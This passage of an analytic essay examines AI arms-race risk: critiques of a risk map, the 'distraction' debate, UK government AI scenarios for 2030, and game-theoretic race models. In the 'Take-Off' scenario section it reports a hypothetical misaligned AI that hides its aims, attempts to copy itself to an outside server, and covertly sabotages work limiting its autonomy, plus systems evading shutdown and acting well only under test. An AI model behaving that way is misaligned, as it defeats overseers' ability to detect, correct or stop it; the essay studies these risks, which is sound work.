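A full estimate would need numbers like these for every arrow, and would have to avoid counting the same catastrophe twice, since a war, for example, could both divert resources and spread disease. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest this as future work, but expect it to be challenging and speculative. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, notes that data on unprecedented risks may be scarce or unreliable, so most of the numbers would have to come from expert judgement.

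### What the map leaves out

Counting the map's arrows can mislead, because the arrows have no numbers attached. Ord, whose list of risks the map mostly follows, put the total risk from natural disasters over the coming century at about one in 10,000, against one in ten for misaligned AI. If an arms race diverted so many resources that natural risk doubled, total risk would rise by only 0.01 percentage points. Raising misaligned-AI risk from 10% to 11% would add a hundred times as much.

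So the figure of five out of six is very weak evidence of how dangerous a race would be. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge this, calling conclusions of this kind "speculative at best". Ord's estimates, if roughly right, are also awkward for their thesis, because the risk represented by the arrow to misaligned AGI could easily be greater than that of all the other arrows combined.

They also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits. AI might speed up vaccine design or help astronomers find dangerous asteroids, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help states monitor arms control agreements. On balance, AI might even make us safer from some sources of risk. The map could not show this, because all its arrows represent ways of making things worse.

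Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen consider states in pairs, usually the United States and China, and occasionally mention Russia. They do not treat the EU as a competitor. This fits the evidence on who is racing, but the map cannot show how a third party might ease or worsen the rivalry between the other two.

### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Some AI researchers think talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that governments can pass only so many laws a year and academics cannot study every danger at once. Making rogue superintelligence a global priority would therefore mean doing less about surveillance, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on workers, and also less about climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely,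 partly because AI depends on people for its chips and electricity. Automating the production of both would take a long time and give people many chances to intervene.

This criticism is also about diverted resources, but it blames talk of extinction rather than the arms race. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen answer that work on present harms overlaps with work on existential risk. If surveillance and disinformation are steps towards a catastrophe, reducing them helps with both. This is a good answer for those harms, but a weaker one for something like biased hiring software, which can seriously harm people without making a catastrophe more likely. Anyone who ranked AI's harms by their contribution to existential risk would put such software near the bottom, which is what the critics fear.

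Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain, and showed some of them headlines about AI as an existential threat. Those participants rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently become less concerned about immediate harms. In one experiment, their rating of how serious those harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but there was no such drop in a larger experiment a few weeks later.

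This counts against the simplest version of the objection. But Richards and colleagues also worry about regulators and funders, and an experiment with five headlines is weak evidence of how a ministry sets its priorities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the effect on institutions as an open question.

*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 editorial in Nature, makes a version of the objection that applies to the race. It argues that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop and control it. If so, warnings about superintelligence could be a risk factor in the same way as fear of China. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply that such warnings need not present AI as all-powerful. They also see no evidence that the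 warnings caused the surge of investment in AI, and think the success of ChatGPT explains it better. They are probably right about investment, but their reply is weaker for governments, since the congressional commission that called for a Manhattan Project for AGI did so because it took the power of AGI seriously.

### Catastrophe through interacting crises

Later writers have developed the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe without a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh, who cites Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen as part of this shift, distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions wear down institutions until a shock they would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Bostrom's 2002 paper already included a slow "whimper" in which humanity's potential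 erodes over a long time.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a thought experiment set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Civilisation could probably survive any one of these problems, but they worsen each other and sometimes themselves, as when surveillance provokes resistance and the government responds with more surveillance. The 2022 map has no such feedback loops.

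Bales explains how one crisis could make another worse. Inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state, while the rich, who can buy protection from many of AI's harms, would have less reason to address them. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what had gone wrong. Society could also run out of capacity to respond, as British hospitals nearly did at the peaks of the COVID-19 pandemic. A race could use up resources both directly, as in the diverted-resources path, and through the damage done by AI.

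None of this shows that such a collapse is likely. Bales compares the exercise to NASA working out how a space mission might fail, and claims only that the danger is plausible enough to study. Kasirzadeh does not try to say how much disruption would be too much. There is also some reason for doubt, because the world recovered from two world wars, the 1918 influenza pandemic and the Great Depression, which all fell within about thirty years.

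Racing would make recovery harder because the next shock might arrive before anyone had dealt with the last. *Against racing to AGI* lists accumulative catastrophe among the dangers of a race, on the grounds that rapid advances could bring one disruption after another. Solving the technical problem of alignment would not remove this danger, because an AI that did exactly what its owners wanted could still put millions of people out of work or help someone attack a power grid.

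## The race in the UK Government Office for Science's scenarios for 2030

The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote scenarios in which AI's abilities, its safety and relations between states all change together, whereas Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mapped separate links between AI and catastrophe. The office produced three documents between 2023 and 2026. In the first, rivalry between states is one uncertainty among many. In the latest, an arms race between the United States and China is a large part of what goes wrong in the worst of five scenarios. None of the three is government policy, and none gives a probability of catastrophe.

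### Competition in the 2023 risk paper

The Government Office for Science published *Future risks of frontier AI* in October 2023, shortly before the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. The office consulted more than 50 experts, whose predictions for when AGI would first arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never. It was wary of the early dates because many people who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it. It also suggested that focusing on AGI might not be productive, since a model could far surpass people at some tasks, lag behind them at others, and be dangerous without meeting any definition of AGI.

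The office found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future AI could threaten humanity's existence, but reported that many experts thought this highly unlikely. To do so, an AI would have to outpace the measures meant to contain it, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off.

The paper describes three pathways to disaster, one of which begins with fierce competition between companies. One company wins a technical edge and exploits it until its model runs many key systems, or underlies the other models that run them. The disaster results from this company's win, because its model is not safe or controllable enough for the role and the systems fail in unexpected ways. The other two pathways do not require a race. In one, a misaligned system that can improve itself avoids correction. In the other, people come to depend on systems they do not understand and cannot give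 up.

States matter in the paper mainly because nobody could predict how far they would cooperate. The office warned that requiring developers to be open about their models would achieve much less if only a few countries did so.

### How the office built its scenarios

The 2023 paper contained short versions of five scenarios for 2030. The Government Office for Science published the full versions in April 2025 in *AI 2030 Scenarios*, a report dated January 2024.

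The office began with 27 factors that were both important and uncertain, and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI is, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. It reduced each of these to two extremes, which gives 32 combinations. Staff then compared the outcomes in pairs and removed combinations containing any pair that could not plausibly occur together, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. Finally, the office scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty and wrote a story to fit. More than 70 experts contributed to the work.

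The office wanted other departments to test their own policies against these futures, so it assumed that the UK government would do nothing new. It also left out any future that was mostly pleasant. The scenarios are therefore darker than a fair sample of possible futures, and the number of bad ones can't be used to estimate how likely a bad future is.

In this first set, the race between states and the arrival of AGI occur in different scenarios. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", states race to develop AI before their adversaries do, and cooperation scores 1. But the AI is mostly narrow, meaning each system is good at a limited range of tasks. Safety scores 5, and people talk less about existential risk from AGI than they did in the early 2020s. The main harms are unemployment and poverty.

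In the scenario "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", AGI, or something sold as AGI, arrives. Governments have tried to work together and made some progress. Safety scores 4 because the system has passed the agreed checks, although its evaluators cannot tell whether it behaves well only because it recognises that they are testing it. The office thought this scenario had the greatest potential of the five for both benefits and catastrophe. Its experts disagreed about whether such a catastrophe was plausible by 2030.

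The office considered a race in which states disregard safety to build up capability, but only as a "wildcard", its term for something possible but unlikely by 2030. An AI that improves itself until it becomes a superintelligence was another wildcard. Two and a half years later, the office published a single main scenario that included both a race that overrides safety and AI that speeds up its own development.

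### Take-Off

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the first set of scenarios in June 2026. By then, the length of software task that a leading model could complete about half the time had grown, by METR's measure, from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase.

The office kept its method but made job losses to AI a separate, sixth uncertainty. Four of the five new scenarios are rewrites of old ones. The office still advised policymakers not to fixate on AGI, though it wrote that only American or Chinese laboratories had the means to achieve it within five years.

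Its language about danger became firmer. AI could now cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene. In the first set, the experts had thought it plausible that very capable AI would set off an arms race. The 2026 document describes arms race dynamics "as we see today", which goes further than the evidence about the Chinese state supports. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a US–China contest for dominance a fiction, was among the outside experts who advised on the document or reviewed it. (The office notes that the experts do not necessarily share its views.)

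"Take-Off", the successor to the Knife's Edge scenario, begins with an intelligence explosion. From 2029, the leading systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These systems are more capable than AGI but probably fall short of superintelligence, because they outperform experts by a large margin only in certain fields.

The leading American companies have joined a public-private partnership, and the US government gets exclusive early access to the best systems. China has nationalised its AI sector and is close behind. The narrow lead makes both sides nervous, because even a small advantage might let one country use cyberattacks to leave the other "blind and defenceless".

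The leading American system acquired goals of its own during training, including resisting human control, and nobody noticed. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server. The people in charge dismiss such warnings, partly because they fear falling behind and partly because the system hides its aims well. Each incident looks isolated, and each repair seems to work. The people in charge give it control of critical systems, where it covertly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. Humans still sign off on major decisions, but they mostly approve recommendations that they struggle to understand.

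States behave more and more recklessly to avoid being left permanently behind. America's adversaries develop swarms of armed drones that can fight without human intervention. Automated systems leave leaders less time to think, and it is hard to tell who is responsible for a cyberattack, so a miscalculation could start a war.

The scenario ends in 2030, before any catastrophe. The economy is growing as fast as in the post-war boom, but unemployment is worse than in a recession. The office suggests only in its outlook to 2040 that the system might do severe harm to keep or gain power, which in the most extreme case could threaten humanity's existence.

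Ordinary training causes the misalignment in this scenario, and could do so in a world without rivals. The race adds a reason to ignore the warnings and hand over control quickly. It is only partly responsible for these failures, because a system that deceives its developers so well might also have fooled more patient ones. Without a race, somebody would have had more time to investigate the leaked memo, but they might not have found anything. The states' recklessness depends much more directly on the race and would mostly disappear without it.

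### What the scores can show

The Government Office for Science gave its 2026 scenarios these scores. A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and a high score for displacement means that AI replaces many workers.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
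| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Cooperation is at its lowest in both "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", but security is 4 in the first and 1 in the second. So in the office's scenarios, poor cooperation alone does not cause a disaster. In "Transformation Economy", AI is only as good as the average person at most cognitive tasks, and researchers have made good progress on getting it to do what its operators intend. Two American companies dominate, and open-weight models are about 18 months behind. The harm is mostly economic, with unemployment at recession levels.

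The two cooperation scores of 1 describe different things, so they do not show that a world could race hard and stay safe. The bottom of the scale stands for rivalry over the most powerful and militarised AI, which fits "Take-Off" well. In "Transformation Economy", the cooperation part describes countries like the UK depending on foreign technology, and there is no arms race. The security may not last either. The office warns that completely automating AI research could suddenly produce systems far beyond human experts, which would be harder to keep under control.

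"Augmented Growth" scores highest on both cooperation and security, but even the top of the cooperation scale allows for strategic competition and military AI. In this scenario, allies have agreed on safety standards, but compliance with the wider international rules is only partial. Verification is still hard, and governments increasingly suspect some countries of cheating.

In "Augmented Growth", dangerous AI incidents spur safety research and lead governments to cooperate, whereas the incidents in "Take-Off" change nothing. One plausible reason is that people in "Augmented Growth" can see how serious the incidents are, while in "Take-Off" the AI conceals this. If so, whether an incident slows a race may depend on how well developers can work out what caused it.

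Rivalry can also slow AI progress. In "Open Frontier", geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes computing power scarce. Rogue systems still do serious harm, causing service outages and evading shutdown, even though capability scores only 1. In "Slow Burn", slower progress makes China more likely to overtake the United States, so a slowdown would not necessarily end the race.

The weakness of all these comparisons is that people chose the combinations. The office said it lowered cooperation from 2 in the "Knife's Edge" scenario to 1 in "Take-Off" because the race was now a key theme. It chose the lower score to fit the story, so the score cannot be evidence for the story.

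The correlation between cooperation and safety depends heavily on which scenarios are included. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Between cooperation and safety, it is about 0.2 in the first set of scenarios and 0.7 in the second. Much of the rise comes from "Augmented Growth", which the office added to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. Without that scenario, the figure for the second set falls to 0.4. None of the rise reflects new evidence that cooperation matters more for safety. The scores are also rough, since the text gives "Augmented Growth" a 5 for cooperation but the description of its chart puts it at around 4.

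Some of the judgements behind the combinations also have little support. The experts consulted by the Government Office for Science for the first set thought that low cooperation went with less safe AI. Their recorded reason is that the world of 2023 had both and that the two might plausibly be related. Some of the people who research racing, including Belfield and Kasirzadeh, also contributed to the 2023 paper, so the scenarios do not independently confirm that research.

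Six scales of five points give 15,625 possible sets of scores, and the office wrote stories for five of them. These stories can show that a combination of scores is coherent. "Take-Off" shows that a race, a misaligned system and a reckless government could all be part of one believable sequence of events by 2030, and where somebody might have interrupted it, but it cannot show how often a race would end that way.

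### Europe's place

Europe does best in the scenarios where AI progresses slowly. In "Open Frontier", the Government Office for Science describes a competitive market of American, European and Chinese providers, in which middle powers depend less on the United States. Cheap open-weight models are good enough for most purposes, so providers can find customers without having the largest data centres. However, China is the default supplier outside the United States and Europe, and sets the standards in most regions.

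In "Augmented Growth", the leading systems come from several American companies, and Europe exerts its influence through rules. The EU establishes shared safety standards with its allies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The office does not name China as a partner in these standards, so the scenario's score of 5 for cooperation does not mean that the United States and China have settled their differences.

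In the "Take-Off" scenario, no European developer is at the frontier. The Five Eyes get limited access to the best American systems several months after the US government, and the public gets them several months after that. No EU country belongs to the Five Eyes, so EU governments would apparently get these systems only when the public does, leaving them about six months behind the frontier at a time when a small lead could decide a war.

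These are passing mentions in documents written for British officials, and they probably understate what the EU could do. "Take-Off" includes export restrictions on advanced chip technology, for example, but gives no role to ASML and its lithography machines.

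## Why rivals accept more risk than they would choose together

In the "Take-Off" scenario, leaders dismiss warnings and behave recklessly. But rivals can end up taking far too much risk even if all of them are careful and would much rather avoid a catastrophe. A developer that cuts its precautions gets ahead of its rivals. If the rivals make the same cut, nobody is any further ahead, and whoever wins builds a more dangerous AI.

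Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, makes this precise with the idea of a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. For example, when everyone at a concert stands up, nobody sees better than if everyone had stayed seated, but anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage.

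### A model of the race

Many later models of AI races build on the one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution).
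- The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s, and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.
- A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely.

Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival's safe win. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. A government that expects its rival to impose a permanent tyranny would have an e close to 1. The range μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

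Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both take every precaution, each has a 50% chance of a safe win. If one team then cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of finishing first rises to 59.5%, and its chance of a safe win rises to 0.9 × 59.5%, or about 53.6%. The team therefore gains from the cut, and the other team, whose chance has dropped to 40.5%, has the same reason to cut.

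To find where the cutting stops, suppose that all n teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε. This has two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win is worth the difference, se. The gain is therefore εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The loss is ε/n.

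In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives the paper's formula, s = μ/(ne). If μ/(ne) is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(ne).

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of s = 1/2 and face a 50% risk of disaster, while three teams choose s = 1/3 and face a 67% risk. An extra team raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous. Halving enmity to 0.5 cuts the risk to 33% for three teams and to zero for two.

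Teams with e = 1 would do much better if they could bind each other to s = 1, because the extra risk they all take doesn't raise any team's chance of winning. With two teams, each would still win half the time, but its chance of a safe win would be 50% instead of 25%. With three teams, that chance would be 33% instead of 11%.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the value of μ for AGI, and at μ = 3 even three bitter enemies would take every precaution. The useful results are that risk rises with enmity and with the number of teams, and falls when haste gives little advantage. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, likewise finds that more competitors make each laboratory race harder, and that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

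### What rivals know about each other

One result surprised even Armstrong and colleagues. Teams that know more about who is ahead tend to take more risk. Their formulas, with μ = 1, give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
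| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

Suppose everyone knows the leading team is ahead by an amount Δ. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below the leader's level, s. Overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The leader is secure only if overtaking is the worse option, so s can be no higher than Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level can be no higher than 0.2, which means the risk of disaster is at least 80%. If the lead is zero, both teams drop every precaution.

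A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's cannot tell whether the race is close. A small cut in safety would probably not change who wins, so it isn't worth much danger. Once the team knows that its rival is right behind, the same cut looks likely to decide the race. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk if it is weak and is careful if it is strong.

However, the uninformed teams in this model don't tend to overestimate their rivals, whereas governments do, as the fears of a German bomb and a missile gap showed. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) point out that overestimating a rival can lead a side to put too much into capability and too little into safety, and that a side that learns it is far behind may give up on the prize, which lowers the risk. Better intelligence about China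 would therefore probably make the race safer if it revealed that Beijing was not trying to reach AGI first, but more dangerous if it revealed a Chinese project a few weeks behind.

### Which game the blocs are in

People who think the race is unstoppable often call it a prisoner's dilemma. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised this game in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. Police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both are better off if they both stay silent than if they both betray.

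In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each would rather hunt the stag, but only if the other does too. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, models capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and brinkmanship as chicken.

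The same contest can be any of these, depending on how dangerous the players think it is. The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* shows this with a simple model of two rivals who can each race to superintelligence or hold back. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing −1, and a catastrophe −9 to each side. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The table gives one side's expected payoffs. Its last row drops the post's assumption that catastrophe is equally likely whether one side races or both do.

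| Game | Chance of catastrophe | Both hold back | Only we race | Only they race | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5% if anyone races | 0 | 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.45 |
| Stag hunt | 20% if anyone races | 0 | −1.0 | −2.6 | −1.8 |
| Chicken | 5% if one races, 20% if both do | 0 | 0.5 | −1.4 | −1.8 |

At 5%, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both sides race and end up with −0.45 instead of the 0 they would get if both held back. At 20%, each side does best to race if the other races and to hold back if the other holds back. There are then two equilibria, and both sides prefer the one without a race. In the chicken row, each side does best to do the opposite of the other. The danger in chicken is that each side tries to convince the other that it will never give way, and neither gives way.

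The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when a side no longer prefers winning alone to mutual restraint. With these payoffs, that happens when the chance of catastrophe reaches 10%. If a catastrophe were only as bad as winning is good, the chance would have to reach 50%.

This point holds however bad losing would be, even though much of the case for racing rests on the fear of losing. But the worse it would be to lose, the more each side needs to trust its rival before holding back. In the stag hunt above, holding back is worthwhile if the rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing were twice as bad, that figure would rise to 55%.

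*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar result with a model in which one of two countries is certain to build AGI and each decides only whether to hurry. The first to build it receives A and the other receives B. A country that does not hurry beats one that does with probability x, and if either hurries, the danger lowers both countries' payoffs by c. If only one country hurries, its chance of being first rises from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than c, but if it is less, mutual patience is also an equilibrium. For example, with A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the gain is 24, so mutual patience is an equilibrium if c is more than 24.

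Two papers suggest that rivals may cooperate if the risk of disaster is high enough. In the game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), when players can only be always safe or always unsafe, mutual unsafe development is the only equilibrium if the risk of disaster is below about 52%. Mutual safety is the only equilibrium above about 92%, and both are equilibria in between. The thresholds are so high because a player in this game loses only its winnings in a disaster. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

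*The Manhattan Trap* argues that states which put survival first are in a stag hunt, because a race to superintelligence could lead to war or a loss of control. The argument holds if those states believe the danger is real. According to the blog post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more, which is high enough to produce a stag hunt with the payoffs in the table. White House advisers who call imminent AGI a distraction presumably think the danger is much lower. As far as anyone can tell, Beijing expects to gain less from arriving first, which should make mutual restraint more attractive to it.

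Restraint is stable only if both sides believe they are in a stag hunt. If Washington believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, it will race whatever China does. Beijing's best reply is then to race as well, even if it would have preferred that both hold back.

A lead can also break up a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard who can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, or pause to make their AI safe. The figures here are calculated from the paper's formulas, assuming a winner-takes-all prize and moderate uncertainty about who would win. If the two sides are level, a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is at least 0.76 times as bad as winning is good. If the frontrunner would win 80% of the time when both raced or both paused, it would pause whatever the laggard did once that ratio reached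 0.27, but the laggard would not join in until it reached 1.8. Between those values, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, an outcome the paper calls subversion.

### Why a worse catastrophe may not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that making the catastrophe worse would not stop the race, contrary to what the reasoning so far suggests. In its model, the player who deploys AGI first gets nearly all the benefit, but if the AGI is misaligned, both players suffer equally. The severity of the catastrophe therefore does not affect a player's choice between leading and following. Players may deploy even when they expect to lose by it, because they expect to lose more by coming second.

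The same cancellation occurs in the stag hunt row of the table. Against a racing rival, racing is worth −1.8 and holding back is worth −2.6. The risk of catastrophe accounts for −1.8 in both cases, so racing stays 0.8 ahead however severe the catastrophe is. Tan's result is therefore compatible with the stag hunt. The severity of the catastrophe matters a great deal to a side's choice, but only until that side takes it for granted that the other will race. Tan similarly describes the model as one of a race already under way.

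Two of the model's assumptions may make it bleaker than reality. First, Tan compares leading and following at the same moment, so if one side holds back, its rival deploys an AGI with just as little safety research behind it. If holding back delayed deployment by even a few months, it would reduce the risk for everyone. Second, Tan assumes that an accident hurts both sides equally, as does the model of Armstrong and colleagues, according to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). But a smaller accident, such as the failure of the developer's own power grid, would mainly hurt the country that caused it.

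A side that thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two AIs' chances of being safe. If the harm is 9, and a side believes its own AI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%, the premium is 0.9, almost as much as the prize for winning. The premium grows with the harm, which makes it more worrying than the cancellation. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman, who run competing companies and cannot all be right that theirs is the safest.

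### When safety advances lead to bigger risks

Better safety research would lower the risk of whatever the racers do, but it could also lead them to do something riskier, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) works out when this effect, known as risk compensation, would cancel the benefit.

In one model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait or use the technology, choosing either a powerful version that it barely understands or a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. A state that waits long enough learns enough to win without any danger, unless its rival reaches that point or causes a disaster first. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1.

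In one example, enmity is fairly low (e = 0.3) and one state is ahead of the other. If using the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster below about 17%, both states use it at every stage. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the other state catches up, both use the weaker version, which carries a 5% risk.

Suppose that researchers reduce the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16%. States that would have waited, or used the version with a 5% risk, now use the most powerful one instead, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises. Further improvements do lower the total risk, because the states are already using the most dangerous version and cannot switch to a riskier one.

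Risk compensation is a smaller problem between bitter enemies, because they use the most powerful version of a technology even when it is very dangerous. Making it safer is therefore more likely to help. If American and Chinese developers would deploy AGI almost regardless of the danger, then doing safety research and sharing it are both good ideas in this model. Risk compensation is more of a worry for technology that states are holding back. Stafford and colleagues cite fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had not fielded for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement might persuade them that the weapons were safe enough to use.

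The other main finding of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that a close race is the most dangerous kind when everyone knows everyone's capability. The results differ because the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can wait for a safe version. Two equal rivals each have a decent chance of reaching it first, so they have some reason to be patient. A laggard that hates to lose, and could still win with what it has, lacks that reason, while one with no real chance gives up. On public benchmarks, the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, so if enmity is high, China may be the dangerous kind of laggard.

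### How well the assumptions fit

Armstrong and colleagues model a race for a single prize, which ends when somebody wins. If knowledge leaks as quickly as Arbel and Tokson think, a rival's win is less of a disaster, so enmity and risk are lower. Abraham and colleagues add that coming second could even be an advantage. If the United States and China want different prizes, they also have less reason to take risks to beat each other.

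Roussel and colleagues mention, as a limit of their model, that the loser might carry on and build its own AI. If two teams with a safety level of 50% both finished, and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 75%, compared with 50% if only one finished.

Governments and companies can also change course, but the simplest models give them a single choice. Abraham and colleagues therefore repeat their game, with some chance that AGI arrives in each round. Each country can then threaten to hurry for good if the other hurries once. With the earlier numbers and a loss of 14 from the danger, the single game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that, in each round before AGI, a country gets 1 more when both are patient than when both hurry, and 3 more when it hurries alone than when both do. The threat then keeps both countries patient if the chance of AGI arriving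 in any one round is below about 56%. Above that, too few rounds are likely to remain for the threat to deter them. A pact that works while AGI seems distant could therefore collapse when AGI seems close.

The threat also works only if each side can see what the other is doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously, and finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time. This is nearly the opposite of the advice to keep rivals uninformed. Ignorance helps in a game where each team chooses its precautions once and alone, but it makes an agreement between rivals harder to keep.

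Another questionable assumption is that precautions only slow a team down. Some also make a product more reliable, which helps to sell it. Suppose this benefit offsets half the speed a team loses for each unit of safety. In the formula for uninformed teams, this has the same effect as doubling μ. Two teams with e = 1 would then take every precaution, and the risk with three teams would fall from 67% to 33%. A model cannot show whether real precautions have this benefit, because that depends on how developers behave.

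Finally, most of these models treat a state as one player with one set of aims. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing games about the future of AI, distinguishes races between companies, between state-backed companies and between states. It notes that governments tend to focus on competition with China, while laboratories focus on developing AI quickly. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president must consider the next election, which may reward choices that harm the country in the long run.

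In the model, counting the United States and China as two teams gives a 50% risk with μ = 1 and e = 1, but counting three American laboratories and one Chinese laboratory as four teams gives 75%. The true figure would depend on how much the American laboratories mind losing to each other, but Armstrong and colleagues assume the same enmity between every pair of teams. With either count, an agreement between the United States and China would not end the race unless it also bound the companies.

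### A third bloc far behind

If every team knows the others' capabilities, adding the EU as a third team does not change the risk, because the EU is far behind the frontier and only the gap between the top two teams matters. Suppose the capabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, with e = 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 because of the second team, and the third could not overtake the leader even by dropping every precaution. The calculation in which a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67% gives all three teams the same chance of being the most capable, which does not fit the EU.

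When Stafford and colleagues extend their model to three players, the safest arrangement depends on the level of enmity and on the laggards' chance of winning with what they have. One leader with two laggards is safest when either is low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either, and this is the arrangement closest to the United States, China and the EU. They also warn that a laggard with little hope of winning becomes more reckless as it starts to catch up. A European crash programme that got halfway to the frontier could therefore be worse for everyone's safety than either staying behind or drawing level.

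A trailing bloc might also agree to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the trailing party promises not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal could suit the EU, which is not trying to be first.

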